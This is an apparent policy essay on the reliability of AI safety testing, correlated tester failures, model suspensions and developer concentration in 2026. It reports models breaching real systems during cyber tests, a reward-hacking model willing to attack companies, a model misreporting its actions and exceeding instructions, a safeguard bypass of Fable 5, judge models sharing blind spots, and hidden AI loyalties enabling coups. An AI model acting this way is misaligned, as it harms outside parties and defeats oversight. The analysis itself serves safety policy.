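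A fault that testers miss also reaches every firm that uses the model. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends) as severe as that seen in the incidents of 2026. Firms could have read those audits carefully without learning of the problem. Anthropic has since added tests for it, including a deliberately faulty exercise with no permitted solution.

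### When the tested model disappears

Even a good test loses its value when the model changes. On 12 June 2026 the White House issued a directive to ban foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, and many companies with access were using it to look for software flaws and test defences. More than a hundred executives asked the government to lift the ban. Customers were using Fable 5 again by the end of August.

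This directive restricted models rather than chips, but a chip restriction could have the same effect if a developer lost the compute that runs its model. The delay afterwards depends on how many firms need testers at once. Suppose 150 firms must test their products on a replacement, each test takes a specialist 20 working days, and 30 specialists are available. The last firm would wait 100 working days, or almost five months, for the 3,000 days of work to be finished. If the firms were spread evenly over five models, losing one would affect 30 firms, and the last would wait 20 working days.

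A firm can avoid an interruption by switching to another model within minutes, but its safety tests covered only the old one. The replacement may respond to the same instructions or use the firm's tools differently. Routine updates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If a developer updates its model every 60 days without warning and a full retest takes 21 days, the product runs on an untested model 35% of the time.

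### Why three tests may be little better than one

The beta-factor model, engineers' simplest tool for common-cause failures, also works for safety tests. Let each of *n* tests miss a share *Q* of all flaws, and let β be the proportion of those misses that come from a cause common to all the tests. The rest happen independently. The share of flaws that every test misses is then approximately

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ.

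Three independent tests that each miss 10% of flaws together miss 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If 20% of each test's misses come from a cause common to all three, they all miss the same 2% of flaws. The remaining misses, if independent, add about 0.05% (0.08³). The total, 2.05%, is about twenty times the rate for fully independent tests.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | One test | Two tests | Three tests | Ten tests |
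|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.59% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.05% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

With β at 20%, adding seven more tests to the first three barely reduces joint misses. Halving β to 10% while keeping three tests would cut joint misses to about 1.1%. A government that wants better testing should therefore care less about the number of certificates than about whether the testers all use the same public question set, the same contractor's test environment or the same description of the model from its developer.

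Nobody has measured β for AI safety tests, but a developer could do it by planting flaws in a model. If each of three testers missed 20 of 200 planted flaws and all three missed the same four, β would be about 20%. (If their misses were independent, an average of only 0.2 flaws would escape all three.) Anthropic has already built a suitable model. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large model trained on 80 environments in which models can earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to attack other companies' systems to succeed at its task. Several testers could examine such a model without being told what was wrong with it.

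The formula also shows when concentration reduces harm. Suppose testers can carry out twelve tests a year. Twelve developers with equal market shares would get one each, and every test would miss 10% of flaws. If only four developers remained, each would get three tests, which would jointly miss 2.05% of flaws with β at 20%. Each missed flaw would affect three times as many products. If it therefore did three times the harm, total harm would fall by about four fifths. If it did nine times the harm, the total would still fall by almost 40%. In that ninefold case, however, a β of 50% would raise total harm by half, and the break-even point is a β of about one third. These calculations assume that all models have equally many flaws and that testers use the time they save to test the remaining models.

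### Models that judge models

Human testers can't read every answer in a test with thousands of runs, so developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers. This can raise β, because the grader may have the same blind spot as the model it grades.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models are. Two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly will agree 81.3% of the time, mostly because both are right. The researchers subtract this expected agreement from the actual agreement and divide the result by the largest possible excess. If two models with the same accuracy agree 88% of the time, their similarity is (88 − 81.3)/(100 − 81.3), or 0.36. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also accounts for how confident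 the models are.

In the main experiment, 39 models answered 8,707 difficult questions in their own words. Nine models then judged each answer right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that is justified, because an accurate judge resembles other accurate models, which deserve higher marks. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large version of the Chinese model Qwen, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right to the small Qwen's 41%.

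Choosing a judge from a rival company doesn't necessarily solve this. Like Kim and colleagues, the researchers found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. So the best available judge for a frontier model may also be the one most likely to overlook its errors.

The judges were open-weight models from 2024, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions with known answers, which are very different from tests of an agent that hides what it is doing. The measure also treats all wrong options as equally tempting, so Jo and colleagues' objection to simple counts of shared errors applies here too. However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks. The evidence is still good enough reason not to count a model's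 verdict as an independent check. A simple program that checks whether a customer's record has changed would make different mistakes from a second model that reads the first model's explanation.

Model-based monitors can also raise so many false alarms that reviewers may get used to dismissing them. If one test run in 10,000 goes dangerously wrong, a monitor that catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless runs raises about a hundred false alarms for each real one. At Anthropic, reviewers of training environments dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

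### One contractor, four developers

Irregular, a security company, tests how well unreleased models can carry out cyberattacks. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, four of the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates. In spring 2026, models from all four reached the open internet during its tests and broke into real systems.

| Developer | Date of disclosure | What it reported |
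|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Breaches at three organisations after a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A breach of a real website that had the same name as a fictional target |
| Meta | 5 August | A breach of an outside service after a "misconfiguration by Irregular" |
| Google | 18 September | Breaches at three companies, after which the model stopped by itself |

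*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed, after Google's announcement, that all the breaches were part of the same issue, although four announcements in seven weeks had made them sound like separate incidents. Irregular also confirmed that it had told the developers in late July. The accounts of OpenAI and Meta come from *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026), and the account of Google comes from *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* (The Brussels Times).

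Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. The company's engineers had invented a company name that matched a real web address, and the test environment had internet access by mistake. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who objects that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident. Anthropic's account partly supports him, because its three incidents arose in three different scenarios. All three involved the open internet connection, but the invented name explains only one of them. Four developers had bought tests that looked separate but relied on the same wrong assumption, which is the kind of dependence β measures.

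The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, and nobody noticed for about three months. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and that the problem appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced ones, often after hundreds of steps. At half an hour each, reading 5,000 transcripts in three eight-hour days would take about 104 people. Anthropic concedes that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the test environment's settings, and that its monitoring neglected outside evaluations most of all.

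The discovery led Anthropic to stop all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It resumed internal ones fairly soon, but the pause in outside testing of unreleased models lasted "several weeks", according to Reuters. During such a pause, a developer can delay its next model or release it with less outside scrutiny. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed outside tests under stricter conditions. Testers must now normally keep the environment offline, verify this before each evaluation, state clearly which systems are off limits and watch the runs as they happen.

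Sharing a contractor also had an advantage. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July. Irregular warned the other developers and disabled the faulty evaluation within days. Four separate contractors would probably not all have made the same mistake, but if they had, each would have had to find it independently.

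Chip restrictions did little to cause this concentration. Four American developers hired the same testing company, probably because few firms have the necessary skills or can be trusted with unreleased models, and no licence required them to do so. Restrictions could make the concentration worse if they reduced the number of developers, because a second testing company might then have too few customers to stay in business.

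A shared tester is also an attractive target. METR evaluates models for both Anthropic and OpenAI. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public models from it and used up many of its credits, according to METR (2026). In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The damage from a successful break-in would now depend partly on where METR's staff work. At Anthropic they use the company's computers, which should keep the most sensitive material off METR's systems.

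Public testers have accidents too. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so its mistake was different from Irregular's.

### Who can afford to test

Testing gets more expensive as models take on longer tasks, because a model that works in steps rereads its earlier steps each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), the model reads about 200,000 tokens in a task of 20 steps. In a task of 200 steps, which is ten times as long, it reads about 20 million, or a hundred times as many. At $5 per million tokens, a run costs $1 for the short task and $100 for the long one, so 30,000 runs cost $30,000 or $3 million. Developers often charge much less for text that the model has just read,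 which reduces the increase but doesn't eliminate it.

Public institutes own much less compute than leading AI developers. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol shared by researchers across Britain, has about 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips, roughly 0.3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That is still a lot for testing, because if one copy of a large open-weight model needs 32 chips, Isambard-AI could run about 170 copies at once. An institute needs no chips of its own to test a closed model, which runs on the developer's hardware. The developer's permission, the price of each run and the time before release limit the institute's testing instead.

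Under the November chip rule, a university in Brazil or another newly controlled country needs a licence to buy even one server of frontier chips. It can still rent them, as most testers would anyway. At $3 an hour per chip, renting 64 chips for a week costs about $32,000. Buying a chip for $40,000 pays off after about a year and a half of continuous use, before counting electricity and staff. If the university needs the chip only a fifth of the time, that rises to more than seven years.

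Renting chips is a poor substitute for owning them if the test uses patient records that must stay in the country and no local data centre has suitable chips for rent. Renting also makes the tester depend on the same large operators as the products it tests. A cloud failure that forces a hospital to switch models could also stop it from testing the replacement.

The rule therefore seems to harm testing less than government priorities do. Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration told developers its planned voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models. Outsiders can examine these models more thoroughly than any others, and nobody can recall them after release.

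### Better testing

Developers could reserve compute for testers, or governments could require them to do so as a condition of chip licences. Half a percent of the five frontier developers' compute would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the capacity of Isambard-AI. At $3 an hour each, these would cost about $800 million a year, which no university could pay. But testers who depend on a developer for compute may hesitate to criticise it, so someone other than the developer should decide who gets the compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) itself says that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company they examine nor depend on it. More compute would not extend Irregular's deadline of two or three days.

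Evaluators embedded inside a developer can get information that no number of test runs would give them. Anthropic has given six METR employees computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged material and some details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

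OpenAI's version is narrower. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, in November it named four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), which examine different matters such as covert misbehaviour and the monitoring of training. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

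These details matter because a developer's records may show problems that its released model does not. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control. The court has not yet ruled on this, but an evaluator who could only send questions to a model could not have counted them. But evaluators who share an office with the developer may come to share its assumptions, which raises β. Anthropic compares its scheme with the supervisors whom governments place in large banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, while METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic.

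Adding independent testers makes sense mainly if they use different environments, judges and methods. Each added tester also increases risk, because it receives a powerful unreleased model, often with reduced safeguards. If each has a 2% yearly chance of losing control of a test, the chance that at least one of five does is almost 10%. Two or three testers who work very differently are probably better than five who work similarly.

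Advance notice of model changes would cost developers little. A developer could announce an update 30 days ahead and keep the old version running until then, so a firm that needs 21 days would finish testing in time. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, because the notice would also alert attackers to the flaw. A developer could release those fixes immediately, describe what changed and let customers run a short set of essential checks first. No promise by a developer would have helped in June 2026, when the government's directive set the timetable.

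Shelby distinguishes between dependencies that have a ready alternative, those where the firm can revert to a simpler process, and those with neither. In one of his examples, a bank switches from fixed rules to a model for spotting suspicious payments. It can return to the old rules only if it has kept them, and it must keep maintaining and testing them because payment patterns change.

A firm can test a second model continuously by sending it a small part of the daily work. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 cases a day and gives 5% of them to its backup. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 would then have a 95% chance of appearing within six days, though staff would still have to recognise it. The bank pays a little more for two contracts, but if its main model suddenly becomes unavailable, it can switch to one its staff already know.

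## Whether approved firms become too important to stop

If most of the firms that use a model have no backup, an official who discovers that it may be dangerous might wait for better evidence before suspending it, because suspension would cut off hospitals and payment companies that can't work without it. A developer that expects officials to wait has less reason to prevent faults. Tested backups would make suspension less harmful, since a bank that has one can lose its main model for a week without much harm to its customers.

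### What a suspension costs

Suppose 2,000 firms depend on a model, and an 18-day suspension would cost each firm without a substitute $200,000 a day. The suspected fault would do $10 billion of harm if serious. An official who compares only these costs should suspend the model once the probability of a serious fault exceeds the total cost of suspension divided by $10 billion.

| Firms without a ready substitute | Cost of suspension | Probability needed to justify it |
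|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.36 billion | 3.6% |
| 25% | $1.8 billion | 18% |
| 75% | $5.4 billion | 54% |

Having more customers does not always make a suspension harder to justify. If the fault harms the customers themselves, for instance through wrong doses in hospitals, doubling their number doubles the harm from both the fault and the suspension, so the probability of a fault needed to justify a suspension stays the same. That probability rises if the victims are mostly outsiders, as in a cyberattack, because extra customers then increase the harm from the suspension but not from the fault.

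Limiting chips to approved firms can leave fewer suppliers to replace one that has to stop. If twenty equal suppliers share a market and one stops, the others need about 5% more computing capacity to take over its customers. If there are only five, the other four need 25% more, and they may have to interrupt their own research to free it up.

A developer also gains less from precautions when officials are less likely to suspend its faulty models. Suppose a suspension would cost the developer $2 billion, and extra precautions would cut its yearly chance of a serious fault from 10% to 5%. Those precautions are worth up to $100 million a year to the developer if officials always suspend faulty models, but only up to $20 million if they do so one time in five.

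Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because others will bear part of the loss. After the US government rescued the bank Continental Illinois in 1984, a senior regulator told Congress that the eleven largest banks were too big to fail. O'Hara and Shaw found in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (1990) that shares in the banks thought to be protected then rose while those of other banks fell, evidently because investors valued the protection.

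A government can rescue a failing bank with money and keep its cash machines running, but money can't immediately make a dangerous AI model safe, and keeping the model running is what creates the danger. Auditing may be a closer comparison. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after US prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice. When KPMG, another of the five, admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled for $456 million and an outside monitor. Fear of leaving large companies with only three auditors to choose from probably played a part.

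### Clearing houses

Governments have deliberately concentrated risk in a few supervised firms before. Banks trade derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on things like interest rates, and if one bank fails, the others may not get what it owes them. A clearing house steps between the two sides of each contract and takes on what each side owes the other. It collects collateral from both, and its members pay into a common fund for losses that the collateral doesn't cover. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments agreed that standard derivatives should go through clearing houses.

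The London clearing house LCH.Clearnet set a good example when Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. It had to deal with $9 trillion of Lehman's interest-rate contracts. It closed or transferred them within weeks, using about a third of Lehman's collateral, and the other members lost nothing.

Yet a clearing house can also increase the amount at risk, as Duffie and Zhu showed in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (2011). Suppose bank A owes bank B $10 million on interest-rate contracts, and B owes A $10 million on credit contracts. The debts cancel, so neither bank loses if the other fails. If the credit contracts move to a clearing house, A still owes B $10 million but has to collect its own $10 million from the clearing house. But the clearing house can offset A's credit contracts with B against A's credit contracts with every other bank.

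In Duffie and Zhu's basic model, *N* banks trade *K* equally large kinds of derivatives. Moving one kind to a clearing house lowers the average exposure only if

*K* < *N*² / (4(*N* − 1)).

With four kinds of derivatives, at least 15 banks must take part. For 12 banks, the same model gives:

| Arrangement for four kinds of derivatives | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| No clearing house | 100 |
| One kind cleared | 102 |
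| Each kind cleared in its own clearing house | 60 |
| All four in the same clearing house | 30 |

A single clearing house for all contracts would therefore handle everyday risk best, but no government could let it fail. Regulators have responded by requiring plans for when a clearing house gets into trouble. Under international principles from 2012, the most important clearing houses must hold enough financial resources to survive the default of their two largest members. They also need recovery plans, which may let them demand more cash from members, reduce payments to those whose contracts have gained value, or cancel contracts. In the EU, public authorities must also prepare to take over if recovery fails.

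These reserves do get used. In 2018 one Norwegian power trader defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm, and the loss used up €107 million that other members had paid into the common fund.

The comparison between clearing houses and compute fails in three ways. A clearing house can estimate every evening what a member's default would cost, but nobody can estimate the damage from a model that might help someone attack a power grid. Debts between two banks can cancel out, but one developer's dangerous model doesn't make another's safer. Clearing house members also pay for one another's failures, which gives them reason to watch one another, while the victims of a cyberattack may have no contract with the developer.

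Recovery plans are still worth copying. A plan for a widely used model could specify which older version would replace it, which customers would get scarce compute first and how long the switch would take. The developer could then rehearse the switch. An official who knew that hospitals could switch within an hour would have much less reason to hesitate to stop the model.

### Stopping models in 2026

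Developers and the US government stopped powerful models or their development several times in 2026.

| What stopped | Who decided | How long | What customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of OpenAI's training (summer) | OpenAI | Two weeks | No model in use |
| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use (September) | OpenAI | 11 days | No model in use |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Indefinitely | An expected improvement |
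| Claude Fable 5 | US government; Anthropic extended the ban to everyone | 12 June to 1 July | A model three days after its launch |

OpenAI paused some of its training over the summer because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller training runs continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's own safety policy had committed it to a pause at the "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House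 official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay Astra's release.

OpenAI itself decided when to begin and end its September training pause. During the pause, it had agents try to break out of its research systems and repaired the flaws they found, then resumed training on 1 October without internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, and said they had not verified the repairs.

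OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to customers. In tests, the model sometimes misreported what it had done or went beyond its instructions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, OpenAI treated this as separate from the September pause and hoped to build future models on the same base.

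OpenAI lost time and money because of these decisions, but no hospital had to switch models. The decisions show that a large developer will sometimes stop its own work, but not whether it would withdraw a model its customers rely on, or whether an official could make it do so.

Fable 5 is a better test of whether an approved firm can be stopped. Anthropic launched it on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the government banned access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

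Anthropic objected that weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, could do the same things, and says its tests confirmed this. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

The officials didn't hesitate. Ashish Tandon, who runs the software company Indusface, said the models had disappeared "inside ninety minutes" (Business Standard, *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*). But there were already signs of the pressure that dependence creates. *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (Pygas, 2026) quotes Anthropic's objection to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Executives also appealed against the ban, and some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, before anyone else.

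Few of those hundreds of millions can have depended on a model that was three days old. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) predicted little immediate economic damage, because probably no European company had yet built its whole business on it. Cash.Online's *Gründliche Prüfung statt Hype* reports that the German company Blockbrain, whose platform offers more than 40 models, had not approved Fable 5 for use, so its customers kept using others. This is Blockbrain's own account, and it also promoted the company.

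The same order a year later could do far more damage. If 5% of a model's remaining fallbacks disappeared each month, as firms dismissed staff or stopped maintaining old systems, about 0.5% would be gone after three days and 46% after a year. The suspension doesn't seem to have changed habits much. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes the researcher Francesca Musiani, who says many European firms still choose American models and clouds for their performance and scale.

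An official's power to stop a model is therefore probably greatest just after its release. A developer could preserve that power for longer by admitting customers in stages and letting hospitals use the model only once they have a working fallback.

### Resilience and its limits

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against policies that limit who may have powerful AI, which they call "nonproliferation". They think such policies are hard to enforce as AI gets cheaper, and that they weaken resilience, society's ability to withstand and repair harm. If only a few companies may supply models, many products share the same flaws and each supplier becomes a single point of failure. Fewer people can also study the technology and build defences, so society is badly prepared if a dangerous model escapes anyway.

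They would put more of the defences where attacks arrive. A model can't detect fraud from a request to write a polite email from a bank, but an email provider can see that the sender's address is false and that thousands of people got the same message. Software companies can also use AI to find flaws before criminals do. The June suspension gives this argument some support, because it took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find such flaws.

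The best reply is that resilience may come too late when a capability favours attackers. A software company can distribute a repair within days, although customers may take longer to install it. Responding to a new disease takes much longer. Even if scientists met the G7's goal of having a vaccine ready in 100 days, an outbreak that began with 100 cases and doubled every week would have reached two million cases by then.

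Encryption could present a similar problem. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Anthropic disclosed at the end of November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, and the White House sees no "immediate and widespread threat". But if someone made it practical, organisations would have to replace encryption in millions of products. In 2022, the US government announced a plan for an earlier change of this kind, which runs until 2035.

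Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to adapt. If they are wrong, their case against restriction becomes much weaker. But restriction may not provide enough time either. The four-month lag of open-weight models is long enough to repair a web browser, but the first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published.

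### Power over the list

Insiders, as well as outside attackers, could misuse powerful AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone seizing power in the past needed many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems could do much of their work. Leaders of governments or companies might make such systems loyal to themselves alone, or insiders might hide a loyalty in a model that an army later uses. A small group could also keep the best systems for hacking or military planning to itself.

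Replacing people matters because a plot that needs fewer of them is more likely to stay secret. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004% with 1,000 participants and 82% with 20.

Having several developers with similar capabilities makes sole access less likely, because one may notice what another is doing and help resist it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want more than one institution to have access to the most powerful systems, along with checks for hidden loyalties. Forethought, a research organisation, compared one Western project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the race within the West but might make China race harder. It could put all its effort into one security system but would also be a more attractive target. Forethought found the effects on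 racing and security uncertain. It was more confident that a single project would concentrate power, so it leaned against having only one.

Current restrictions leave at least five American developers, which is very different from a single project. But these companies are less of a check on the government when it controls something they all need. The Commerce Department licenses chips and also lifted the controls on Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. A developer waiting for a licence may hesitate to criticise the department.

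The Fable 5 case shows how much discretion officials can have. Anthropic complained that officials had not given it detailed evidence of a severe threat. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, later said his officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and substantial compute for tests. These commitments are sensible, but an official could use the same power to extract a political favour.

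Officials need to act quickly in an emergency, so requiring a court's consent before every suspension would be dangerous. They could suspend a model first, then publish their reasons within ten days and let a court review them. The same should apply when they remove a company from a list of chip buyers. Anthropic itself has asked for "a durable, transparent process".

### Agreement among a few

One clear advantage of having few developers is that they can reach an agreement more easily. Five companies form ten pairs that have to trust each other, while fifty form 1,225. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that by mid-September,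 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks.

Within hours of one another on 30 November, leaders of all three companies called for limits. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested, among other things, that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

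These statements are some evidence that a few firms can coordinate, but agreeing in public is easy. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, there was no new law to enforce any of it. President Trump had said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

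Competition law is another obstacle. On 21 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had unlawfully coordinated a slowdown at their paying subscribers' expense. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that lawyers were still debating in November whether such cooperation needs special protection. The antitrust concern has some basis, because five companies that can agree to delay a dangerous model could also agree to raise prices. If the government set the delay by law, the companies wouldn't need a private agreement.

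David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He has a point about fixed costs. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. Lawmakers could require audits only for models above a certain capability, though small models can be dangerous too if users remove their safeguards.

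The six companies that signed the White House accord have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for independent board committees to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Anthropic went further and postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic made this decision alone, as OpenAI did with its pauses, and either company could resume at any time. A joint delay would be harder to maintain because each company would have to believe that the others had stopped.
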